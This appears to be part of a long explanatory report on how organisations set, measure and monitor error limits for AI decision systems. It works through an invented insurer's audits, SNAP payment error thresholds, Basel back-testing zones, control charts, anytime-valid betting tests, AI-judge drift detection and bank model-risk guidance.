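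However, the handlers decided all 100,000 claims, while the AI's escape rate covers only the 87,400 that passed the checks, which are probably the easier ones. Suppose the handlers were wrong on 0.8% of those easier claims and about 6.4% of the rest, which averages 1.5%. The AI's 1.14% is lower than that average but higher than the handlers' 0.8% on the same claims. A fair comparison would measure the AI and the handlers on the same claims, or compare the old process with the whole new one, including the decisions that people now make on stopped claims.

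The old error rate may also have been unacceptable. Perhaps nobody had measured it, and customers may have put up with it only because they had no choice. If the AI can do much better at little cost, a limit of "no worse than before" lets the insurer keep making avoidable mistakes.

### Errors with no accepted rate

An organisation that keeps a separate escape rate for each severity level also needs a separate response for each. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four levels from MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard used in defence and aerospace. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing. After a critical failure, a person must review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff track marginal failures by periodic sampling, and software handles or defers negligible ones.

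For the gravest errors, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, recommend a zero-tolerance rule instead of a rate. In their invented example, an AI agent helps to set up industrial motors, and two of its 25 recommendations break the safe operating limits, a rate of 8% against a threshold of 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, and that range assumes the recommendations are independent. The plant can block an unsafe command without knowing the rate. Mirto and colleagues would block each such command at once and use the rate to decide when to escalate or test the system again. They want thresholds to come from a hazard analysis, and they warn that their own figures are only illustrations.

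Zero tolerance is a rule about what to do when an error is found. No audit can show that the rate is zero. Finding no grave errors in 2,995 reviews is still consistent with a rate of 0.1%, or about 87 grave errors a month among the insurer's released claims. If there are ten such errors in a month, an audit of 1,000 claims has only an 11% chance of including any of them. The insurer therefore needs other defences, such as a fixed rule that blocks these errors and planted errors that test the rule. It also needs somebody outside the claims department to grade severity, because calling an error "grave" now has serious consequences.

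### An official limit: US food benefits

An organisation could also use a limit set by a public authority. One of the most detailed examples is the payment error threshold for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. Congress set the threshold at 6%, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a national error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025.

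The measurement resembles the insurer's audit. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach 2026) describes how each state samples households that receive benefits. Quality-control staff reinterview each household and work out the correct payment, which takes about nine hours per case. Federal reviewers repeat about a third of these reviews, and the USDA calculates the official rate from the results. In fiscal 2023, staff reviewed 45,467 cases from a programme of 22.2 million households. The number of federal reviews per state ranged from 155 in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin.

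The USDA calculates the SNAP payment error rate by adding overpayments to underpayments and dividing the total by all benefits paid. Because the rate measures money rather than decisions, APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* points out that a few large errors can affect it more than hundreds of correct small payments. Reviewers ignore errors of $58 or less in fiscal 2026 and count larger ones in full, so a $59 error adds $59. According to USDA records, this cut-off was $5 until 1999, $25 in 2011, $50 in 2012 and $37 in 2014. Each change alters the measured rate even if payments are as accurate as before.

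The rate also leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly rejects. An insurer that copied the 6% limit along with these definitions would not count its wrongful refusals. If it copied only the number, it would compare a share of decisions with a share of money. For example, if it pays 100 claims of $200 each and overpays one of them by $100, 1% of its decisions are wrong but about 0.5% of the money is paid in error.

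Under a law passed in July 2025, a state's error rate determines how much of the benefits it must pay for. The first bills are due from October 2027, and until then the federal government pays for everything. Bauer and Schanzenbach show where the states would stand on their 2025 rates:

| Measured error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
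| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 0% for two years, then 15% | 6, and Washington, D.C. |

AEI's *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* estimates that states could owe up to $11 billion a year in total. It defends the rule partly because later bills will depend on the error rate from three years earlier, which gives states time to find the money and a chance each year to reduce the next bill.

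The rule in the last row of the table rewards high error rates, at least for two years. The Cato Institute (2026) cites Hawaii, which cut its error rate from 20.94% in 2023 to 6.68% in 2024. Hawaii would owe 5% of its benefits at the new rate, though it would have paid nothing at first at the old one.

The bands are also too narrow for the measurement. The average standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval is 4.4 points wide, while the middle bands are two points wide. A state with a true rate of 5.5% has about a one in three chance of being measured at 6% or more and billed, and one at 6.5% has the same chance of avoiding a bill. In 2023, California's measured rate was so close to 13.33% that sampling error alone could have determined whether it got no bill or one for more than $2 billion.

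Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that year-to-year changes more likely reflect luck than better administration. That is plausible for changes of a point or two, but a 14-point fall like Hawaii's is far too large to be luck, given the typical standard error. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates for the first bill. Taking the lower of two such measurements reduces the expected figure by about 0.6 points, even if the true rate stays the same.

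### Stopping a sound system or passing a bad one

Any rule based on a sample can stop a system whose true rate is within the limit or pass one whose true rate is above it. For a given number of reviews, making one of these mistakes rarer makes the other more common.

SNAP has used two rules. An older penalty, which still exists, applies only if the lower end of a state's confidence interval is above 105% of the national rate for two years running, so uncertainty favors the state. Because this limit is tied to the national rate, it rises if every state gets worse. The new law uses the measured rate itself, with no allowance for chance. A third option is to pass a system only if the upper end of its interval is within the limit, so uncertainty counts against the system.

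This example applies the three rules to the insurer, with a limit of 1.5%, 1,000 reviews a month and one-sided 95% bounds. The sound system has the insurer's actual rate of 1.14%, and the bad one has twice that.

| The system passes if | Escapes allowed in 1,000 reviews | Sound system fails | Bad system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower bound is within the limit | 22 | 0.2% | 49% |
| The measured rate is within the limit | 15 | 11% | 5% |
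| The upper bound is within the limit | 8 | 80% | under 0.1% |

Under the middle rule, the sound system has an 11% chance of failing each month, which means a 77% chance of failing at least once in a year. The strictest rule almost never passes the bad system, but it fails the sound system in four out of five audits. The insurer would need about 6,500 reviews a month for the sound system to pass the strictest rule 80% of the time.

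The right rule therefore depends on which mistake does more damage. A hospital that lets AI clear scans should probably require the upper bound to be within the limit. An insurer whose errors are cheap to correct might require only that the measured rate be within it. In either case, the choice of rule matters at least as much as whether the limit is 1.5% or 2%, and readers can't tell which rule an organisation uses if it publishes only the limit.

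### The Basel traffic light

Bank regulators handle this problem with three zones instead of a single cutoff. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published the scheme in January 1996. Each day, a bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank then counts the days when it lost more than the forecast, which are called exceptions. Over 250 trading days, a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

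With up to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and nothing happens. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone. In the 1996 version, the regulator set the bank's capital requirement by multiplying the model's risk figure by 3 if the model was in the green zone. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions, from 3.4 to 3.85. In the red zone it was 4, and the regulator presumed that the model was wrong.

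The binomial distribution gives the chance of landing in each zone, if exceptions are independent:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (exceptions on 1% of days) | Exceptions on 2% of days | Exceptions on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time but almost never reaches the red zone. The scheme is much weaker at finding bad models. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays green 44% of the time, and even one with three times as many is more likely to be yellow than red.

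The yellow zone reduces the harm from these errors. If a correct model lands there by bad luck, the bank's capital requirement rises somewhat, but the bank can keep using the model. Where crossing a single threshold has severe consequences, as in the SNAP rules, one extra error in the sample can be enough to trigger them. The insurer could set similar zones from its own table: green for up to 8 escapes, yellow for 9 to 22 and red for 23 or more. In the yellow zone, it might double the size of the next audit and have handlers check the low-confidence claims. A sound system would land there 80% of the time, so the insurer needs a response it can sustain most months.

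### Supported, refuted or unresolved

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI systems in general, but doesn't give the system the benefit of the doubt. An organisation writes down each claim about its system, such as "at most 1.5% of released decisions are wrong", and fixes the threshold before testing. It then uses the evidence to classify each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or, with a written justification, not applicable. A claim about a rate is supported only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is at or below the threshold.

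The insurer's audit found 11 escapes in 1,000 reviews. The measured rate of 1.1% is within the limit, but the one-sided upper bound of about 1.8% is above it, so the claim is unresolved. Under the middle rule in the earlier table, the insurer would have reported the same audit as a pass.

The verdict limits what the organisation may do next. If the claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava doesn't allow full deployment while the claim is unresolved. The organisation may run the system in a restricted form only if a tested control outside the model prevents that harm from reaching anybody. Trying the AI on 5% of customers doesn't qualify, because those customers are still exposed to the harm. Every authorisation needs a named person, a date and an expiry date. A major change to the model can make a supported claim unresolved again if the evidence depended on the old version.

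With 1,000 reviews, the scheme would leave a sound system unresolved about 80% of the time, and an organisation that can't do more reviews may start to treat "unresolved" as normal. Srivastava also acknowledges that no one has tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions. Still, the separate category is useful because it keeps a lack of evidence from counting as a pass.

### A declared number and a floor

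The verdict also depends on who picked the threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems but gives no number. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that the firm declare its own number, record the reasons for it and check it against a floor. They apply this to the share of adversarial tests that a system must pass:

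required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − allowed drop)

The baseline is the pass rate that the firm claims in its technical documentation. The floor comes from a published benchmark or an official standard. For an escape rate, where lower is better, the formula turns round:

limit = min(ceiling, baseline + allowed rise)

If the insurer's documentation claims an escape rate of 1.1% and the insurer allows a rise of 0.5 points, the limit would be 1.6%. If there is also a ceiling of 1.5%, the limit would be 1.5% instead. Software can then compare each month's rate with the limit and store the result with the claimed rate, the allowed rise and the ceiling.

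The main benefit is that outsiders can see and dispute the inputs. But the firm chooses two of the three, so the ceiling is the only real constraint. If the insurer documented a baseline of 3%, it would get the loosest limit the ceiling allows. A specialised task like settling claims may also have no suitable benchmark to supply a ceiling. Paul and Nandy say their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement, and they expect court decisions and official standards to provide better ones. Their formula also doesn't account for sampling error, so the firm still has to choose one of the three rules.

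They tried the framework on two company systems, where it found all 12 problems that a manual audit had found. That is good evidence that the checks work, but it doesn't show that the thresholds were well chosen. In one case, 8% of attacks on an advice chatbot produced prohibited advice. The case study reports that this breached the declared threshold but doesn't give the threshold.

### Correctness as well as downtime

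UK financial regulators already require each firm to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that the firm will accept, usually expressed as a length of time. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that such a tolerance misses the typical AI failure, in which the system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. In his example, a lender moves into a new group of customers and its model's scores for loan applications become unreliable, but the service never goes down and nobody records a breach.

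Paul and Nandy describe a real company that rebuilt its advice chatbot's document collection every week without testing the chatbot again. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the underlying model hadn't changed.

For the insurer, a four-hour outage would delay about 550 claims. If the escape rate doubled for a month, there would be about 1,000 extra wrong decisions, and monitoring that only checks whether the service is running would not detect the change. Shelby therefore wants firms to define in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they treat it as having failed.

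Treating it as failed means switching to something else, and Shelby argues that a written fallback without staff is not a control. If the insurer declares that it will return to manual decisions after a breach, it will need about 270 handlers. If those people have left, it can't do this, and it will probably keep the AI running and look for reasons to excuse the breach. A smaller response that it can staff, such as checking the 7,400 low-confidence claims, is more credible.

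### Moving the limit after a breach

An organisation that breaches its limit can fix the system or loosen the limit. Congress is considering the second option for SNAP, where 41 states had 2025 rates at or above 6%. In December 2026, the leaders of the agriculture committees in Congress unveiled a bill that would delay the states' payments until fiscal 2030, according to Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. The bill is not yet law. Republicans had earlier offered a one-year delay, and they agreed to two years after November's midterm elections.

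Loosening a rule is sometimes right. The measurements are imprecise, so there was a good case against these payments from the start, and organisations representing state and local governments had asked for a delay in January. A limit can also be too strict for its system. In Akhtyamov's simulation of a credit business, a 0.5% limit blocked correct updates that a 1% limit let through.

If a breach becomes a reason to change the limit, the limit no longer constrains anybody. The insurer can prevent this by applying any new limit only to future months, publishing the reason for the change and leaving the old verdict on record. For example, if it raises its limit from 1.5% to 2% in June, May's result remains recorded as a breach. Srivastava has a similar rule for exceptions. Somebody has to approve each one with a reason and an expiry date, and the exception doesn't change the verdict on the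 evidence.

### Who bears the escapes

The person who sets the limit is often not the one who suffers from the errors. Suppose the insurer bears only $50 of the $600 cost of an escape, and the customer bears the rest. Counting only its own costs, the insurer saves money with a $6 check only where more than 12% of decisions are wrong. It would therefore stop checking the low-confidence claims, 10% of which are wrong, and let 740 errors a month escape that were well worth preventing.

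Compensation reduces the gap but doesn't close it. If the insurer must pay the other $550 to wronged customers who complain, but only one in ten does, an escape costs it $105 on average. The break-even rate is then 5.7%, still far above 1%. It would fall to 1% only if the insurer looked for its own mistakes and compensated customers who hadn't noticed them. For systems that could do serious harm, Srivastava requires the person who approves the system to be separate from both the business owner and the evaluators. That helps, but this person usually still works for the firm.

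Even when an outsider sets the limit, it can harm people if it doesn't count the errors made against them. Under the SNAP rules, wrongly paying a household raises a state's error rate, but wrongly rejecting one doesn't. *Paying for Payment Errors* (2026) shows that enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate only if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the state's current rate. A state with a rate of 10% would therefore expect a lower rate if it left out a household whose expected error is 15%, regardless of how much that household needs the food.

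The number of people receiving SNAP fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that the fall is too large for the law's new eligibility restrictions to explain. It says many children, older people and people with disabilities whom those restrictions didn't target are losing benefits. The same law introduced the restrictions and the payment rule, so their effects are hard to separate. The error rate can't show how much each contributed to the fall, because it leaves out everyone whom a state wrongly turned away.

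## How can one tell that the rate has changed?

If the insurer's audit finds 11 escapes in 1,000 reviews one month and 18 the next, the measured rate has risen from 1.1% to 1.8%. The rise may be due to chance, which would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same. But it may also be real, and the insurer releases another 87,400 claims every month while it decides.

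### How small a change a sample can detect

The number of reviews needed depends mostly on how far the true rate is from the limit. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the usual formula:

n = [(a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here *p₀* is the limit and *p₁* is the higher rate the insurer wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate, *a* is 1.645 and *b* is 0.84.

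| Limit | True rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14% | about 32,700 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 |
| 1.5% | 1.7% | about 23,800 |
| 1.5% | 2% | about 4,000 |
| 1.5% | 3% | about 520 |

A monthly audit of 1,000 claims can therefore detect a rate twice the limit fairly reliably, but it will usually miss one that is a third above it. If the insurer had set its limit at 1%, it would need 32,700 reviews, or almost three years of audits, to show that 1.14% is too high, and the rate would be unlikely to stay the same for that long. Doing all those reviews in one month would take about 100 people. Without that many reviewers, the insurer can detect smaller changes only by combining evidence from several months.

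### Control charts and running totals

A control chart plots the measured rate for each period against two limits that the rate rarely crosses by chance alone. Walter Shewhart introduced such charts in the 1920s to monitor industrial production, according to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*. The version for the share of faulty items is called a p-chart, and its limits usually lie three standard errors above and below the normal rate.

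The insurer's normal rate is 1.14% and its standard error is 0.34 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 2.15%. An audit crosses the limit if it finds 22 or more escapes, which happens by chance about once in 300 months. If the true rate doubles, each audit has about a 60% chance of crossing the limit. If the rate rises by half, to 1.7%, the chance is about 14%, and the insurer will wait an average of seven months for an alarm.

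The p-chart judges each month separately, so it ignores the evidence in a run of slightly bad months. A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here *x(t)* is the number of escapes found in month *t*, and *k* is a reference value between the normal number and the number worth detecting. The chart gives an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold *h*. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of months with few escapes doesn't hide a later rise.

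Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used a version for yes-or-no outcomes to monitor births. They set it to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a baby would score low on a standard health check five minutes after birth. The insurer could aim for a similar rise, from about 11 escapes per audit to about 17, with *k* = 14 and *h* = 10. In this invented run, the true rate rises to 1.7% in month 4:

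| Month | Escapes in 1,000 reviews | Change in the total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 | +3 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | +2 | 6 |
| 6 | 19 | +5 | 11 (alarm) |

No single month reached the p-chart's limit of 22. With these settings, the CUSUM takes about four months on average to detect a rise to 1.7%, instead of seven, and gives false alarms about as rarely as the p-chart. Staff can also update a CUSUM after every case rather than at the end of each period. However, it is considerably harder to set up and interpret, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*.

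Either chart can give an alarm when the mix of cases changes, even if the AI hasn't got worse. In surgery, a CUSUM may rise because a surgeon has started operating on sicker patients, so hospitals adjust for each patient's risk. If a storm doubles the number of the insurer's low-confidence claims while the total stays the same, the overall escape rate rises to 1.96%, although the rates among low-confidence and high-confidence claims haven't changed. The alarm is still justified, because more customers are receiving wrong decisions.

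### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The CUSUM's threshold accounts for monthly readings of the chart, but an ordinary significance test doesn't account for repeated use. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but if the insurer runs a separate test each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that anyone who tests daily at this level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. False alarms also accumulate when the tests use overlapping data, but more slowly.

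Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common way to monitor an AI judge, which is to compare its recent grades with a baseline after every new grade. This method raised a false alarm within 240 tests in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. On a second dataset, it did so in 67% of such streams. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

Farran ran seven drift detectors from a popular software library, with their default settings, on 10,000 streams. Four of them raised a false alarm in more than 90% of the streams during the first 2,500 observations, before anything had changed. But a detector called ADWIN did so in only 0.9%, against 3.8% for Farran's own method, and it also found the real changes sooner. So a detector without a long-run guarantee can work very well. The insurer can't know whether one will without trying it on its own unchanged data,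 and a low false-alarm rate over 2,500 cases may not last over 25,000.

### A betting account

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often somebody looks at the result. The easiest way to understand one is as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the escape rate is above the limit. The account grows when a reviewer finds an escape and shrinks when a decision turns out to be right. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the balance after *t* reviews as

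M(t) = [1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)]

Each *z* is 1 for an escape and 0 for a right decision, and *ε* is the limit. The gambler chooses the bet *λ* before seeing the next result. The bet must be at least 0 and below 1/*ε* so that the account can't go negative.

With a limit of 1.5% and a constant bet of 1, each escape multiplies the balance by 1.985 and each right decision multiplies it by 0.985. If the true rate is exactly 1.5%, the average multiplier is

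0.015 × 1.985 + 0.985 × 0.985 = 1

The game is then fair, and at any lower rate the gambler loses on average. A short run might look like this:

| Results | Multiplier | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $1.00 |
| 40 right decisions | 0.985⁴⁰ = 0.546 | $0.55 |
| 1 escape | 1.985 | $1.08 |
| 20 right decisions | 0.985²⁰ = 0.739 | $0.80 |
| 1 escape | 1.985 | $1.59 |
| 10 right decisions | 0.985¹⁰ = 0.860 | $1.37 |
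| 1 escape | 1.985 | $2.72 |

The insurer raises an alarm if the balance ever reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate it will accept. For 5%, that is $20. If more than 5% of gamblers could reach $20 in a fair game, they could stop there, and the average gambler would leave with more than the $1 they started with. That is impossible in a fair game, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. This limit holds no matter when the insurer looks or how long it keeps going, provided that reviewers take the sampled claims in random order.

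At a true rate of 3%, the account reaches $20 after about 550 reviews on average, or just over half a month. By then the insurer has released some 48,000 claims, about 1,400 of them wrong. Smaller changes still take many more reviews to detect. At a true rate of 2%, a bet of 1 is too big, and the account usually shrinks. With a bet of 0.34, the best size for that rate, the account takes about 4,000 reviews to reach $20, which is close to the number needed for the fixed sample in the earlier table.

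The insurer doesn't know the true rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues adjust the bet as results arrive:

λ = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²)

*m* and *v* are the mean and variance of past results. The bet is zero when *m* is below the limit, and it never exceeds half of 1/*ε*. In the paper's experiments with image-recognition models, checking only whether the average error rate had crossed the limit produced many false alarms. The betting test stayed within its allowed false-alarm rate but took longer to detect real problems.

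This method is slow to detect a rise in the rate that follows a long quiet period. After a year at 1.14%, an account with a constant bet of 1 contains almost nothing. If the rate then jumps to 3%, the account needs about 15,000 more reviews to reach $20. Timans and colleagues reduce the delay by using only recent results to set the bet. Farran instead divides the initial $1 among accounts that open at different times. If the insurer opens one account each month, the first gets 1/2 of the dollar, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and the *n*th 1/(n(n + 1)). These shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds for the total. The account opened after a year starts with about half a cent, but it hasn't lost money during that year, and it reaches $20 after about 1,400 reviews.

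### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Human reviews are the expensive part of all these tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by adding prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of human reviews to correct an AI judge's grades.

Their monitor starts from the *nominal risk*, which is the system's average error rate under normal conditions. The organisation estimates it before deployment and calculates an upper bound *U* to allow for sampling error. After deployment, the monitor combines human and AI grades to estimate the average error rate since monitoring began. It then calculates a lower bound *L(t)* that is valid at every step, and raises an alarm when

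L(t) > U + tolerated rise

The tolerance here is a rise above the normal rate, whereas the insurer's 1.5% is an absolute limit. Measuring a rise makes the alarm slower because the normal rate is itself uncertain. Suppose the insurer's first audit finds 11 escapes in 1,000 reviews, and the insurer tolerates a rise of 0.4 percentage points instead of setting a fixed limit. The upper bound on its normal rate is about 1.8%, so it would get no alarm until the lower bound on the current rate passed 2.2%. With the fixed limit, it can compare that lower bound directly with 1.5%.

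Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with one human label and 15 AI labels per step. In a test where images became gradually noisier, a classifier's error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the human labels. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the one that used only human labels.

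The AI grades saved 30 to 40 human labels in each test, which is useful but modest. Alarms came sooner with a better grader. In the language-model test, when the monitor learned how much weight to give the AI grades, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest grader and step 450 with the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Adding AI grades widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound, so a poor grader can delay the alarm. The experiments also accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a monitor held to 5% would be slower.

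Another drawback is that the monitor tracks the average since the start. If the insurer's escape rate is 1.14% for a year and then jumps to 2.5%, the average stays below 1.5% for more than four months, and even a perfect monitor of that average would raise no alarm during that time.

### Monitoring without labels

Some methods need no human reviews after deployment, but they depend on assumptions that only human reviews could confirm. One method, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, replaces the true error with a stand-in, such as the model's own uncertainty, and treats decisions that score high on it as probable errors. It works only if the share of right decisions wrongly flagged doesn't rise above its starting level by more than an allowance for the errors the stand-in misses. The method may raise a false alarm if a new claim form makes the insurer's AI less confident but no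 less accurate, and it may raise no alarm if the AI becomes confidently wrong. In the image test, it hadn't raised an alarm by the end.

A simpler approach is to watch the decisions themselves. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study that ran CUSUM charts on the outputs of chest X-ray software, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts were designed to detect when the software reported a finding more or less often than expected. An insurer could chart its share of refusals in the same way. A jump from one week to the next would be worth investigating, but it might reflect a storm or a new policy rather than mistakes. The chart could also miss mistakes if the AI began to refuse the wrong people while its share of refusals stayed the same.

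### A changed judge or a changed system

If an insurer relies on an AI judge to count escapes, a change in the judge looks like a change in the claims AI. The judge's vendor may update it without notice. The insurer might then roll back a claims AI that was working well, or mistake a real problem in the claims AI for a change in the judge.

Li's solution is a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals, and a betting account tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect these old items, so if the gap moves, the judge has changed. Other accounts monitor the judge's grades on new items for signs that the product has got worse. Under Li's rule, the product is at fault if only these other accounts raise an alarm, and the judge is at fault if the fixed set raises one first or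 within a preset waiting period afterwards.

In the main set-up, the judge regraded one of 200 fixed items after every five new ones. Li then switched the judge from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most grades slightly. The method reported a changed judge in all 60 runs on ratings of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Li's comparison with other methods gives 97% for the chatbot answers, presumably because two of the 60 alarms came before the switch. With only 50 fixed items, regraded a quarter as often, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

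The rule didn't identify the system as the cause in any of these runs, but the system monitor was unlikely to raise an alarm anyway, because it reacts only to falling grades and the new judge was more generous. For a harder test, Li instructed the original judge to choose the lower grade when in doubt, and ran 120 trials on each dataset, half of them with a real fault in the system as well. With a waiting period of 50 items, the rule wrongly identified the system alone as the cause in 29 trials on the chatbot answers and 5 on the summaries. With 300 items, the figures fell to 10 and 0. The longer wait delays the diagnosis but doesn't make the rule more likely to identify the judge as the cause when the judge hasn't changed.

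The insurer could keep a set of 200 old claims whose correct answers are settled. An even mix of escapes and right decisions would be better than a random set, which would contain only two or three escapes and show almost nothing about whether the judge still catches them. The same set can test human reviewers, whose habits also change, if the insurer mixes the old claims into their normal work and they don't recognise them. When the written standard changes, somebody has to settle the answers again, or the judge will seem to have changed when only the rules have.

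### Faults confined to one group

If 2% of the insurer's released claims concern floods, and the escape rate for those claims rises from 1.14% to 10%, about 155 more customers a month receive a wrong decision. The overall rate rises only to 1.32%, which a monthly audit of 1,000 claims can't distinguish from 1.14%. But a separate sample of 100 flood claims would contain about ten escapes instead of one.

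Li found the same problem in an experiment where quality fell in only one topic and the cheap judge used on every item couldn't detect the fall. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it when the stronger judge graded 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, but separate monitors for each topic did.

If the insurer monitors ten types of claim separately, it can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by raising each account's threshold from $20 to $200. Each account then needs about 70% more reviews to raise an alarm, and each type of claim needs its own reviews. The insurer can't do this for every group, so it should choose the groups where errors would do most harm or where it expects the AI to perform poorly.

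Grouping decisions by the handler who checks them can also be useful. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes control charts for AI that outlines organs in radiotherapy scans. Charts for the whole department detected one shift, but the researchers could not link it to over-reliance on the AI. They suggested tracking each user separately, because over-reliance may be easier to see in one person's results than in the department's average.

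### After an alarm

The insurer should first limit the damage. It promised in its declaration that handlers would check every low-confidence claim after a breach, and they can start the same day, before anyone knows the cause. If the alarm came from one type of claim, the insurer can send all claims of that type to people and let the AI continue with the rest.

The insurer should then review a new random sample of claims. The rate measured at the time of the alarm is probably too high, because an alarm is most likely just after an unlucky run of escapes. A new sample gives a fairer estimate of the escape rate and helps show whether the alarm was false. The insurer should decide beforehand how large this sample will be and what result would end the restrictions. Otherwise, staff may keep sampling until they get a result they like.

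Rolling back to the previous version is a sensible precaution if the alarm follows an update, but it helps only if the update caused the problem. If a storm has changed the mix of claims, the old version may do no better. The insurer can find out by running both versions on the same recent claims. If the fixed set shows that the judge has changed, human reviewers should take over the counting until the insurer has remeasured the judge's error rates. Li's rule identifies only the judge as the cause even when the claims AI has changed too, so the claims AI may also have a fault.

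To find the cause, staff can compare the date of the change with records of updates, new policy wording, staffing and unusual events. The insurer also needs a rough date so that it can look for wrong decisions it has already sent out and correct them. The date of the alarm is a poor estimate of when the change happened, because every method takes time to gather evidence. On a CUSUM chart, the last time the total was zero gives a rough starting date. In the example, this was month 2, and the true change was in month 4. Farran's method also estimates the date, and was wrong by an average of 1.2 observations when the change was sudden and affected everything, but by more than 1,800 when the change began in one area and spread.

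The insurer should restart the count once it has fixed the problem. A monitor that averages over the whole period would otherwise still include the bad months, and a betting account that has reached $20 has already raised its alarm. The new account starts at $1, and the old alarm stays on record. Each restart allows another 5% chance of a false alarm, so the insurer should restart only after a documented fix or a confirmed false alarm. If it restarted every month, a sound system could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, the same as with an ordinary monthly test.

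## What do regulators ask for?

Regulators in finance and medicine expect organisations to test their AI and keep monitoring it, but they usually let the organisation choose the measure and the limit. An insurer that rechecks 1,000 random claims a month and holds the result to a limit of 1.5% is therefore largely doing so by choice. Some older rules are stricter. US laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of negative cervical smears, and Congress set the 6% error threshold for food benefits. None of the main rules on AI decisions sets a minimum share to recheck or a maximum error rate.

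Many of these rules also concern only the AI model, so an organisation can follow them fully without learning how many wrong decisions get past its checks.

### US banks and their models

A 2011 letter called SR 11-7 was the main US text on testing bank models for fifteen years. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

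The new guidance keeps the old letter's main methods, such as outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. A bank normally validates a model before using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

Each bank sets its own limits on model error. If outcomes analysis shows persistent errors outside "the banking organization's established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies give no figure for those thresholds, so one bank could accept an error rate of 1% and another 5% for the same kind of loan.

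They don't set a timetable either. How often a bank reports on a model depends on the model's type and importance and on when new data arrives. The 2011 letter told banks to review each model at least once a year, although the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models annually.

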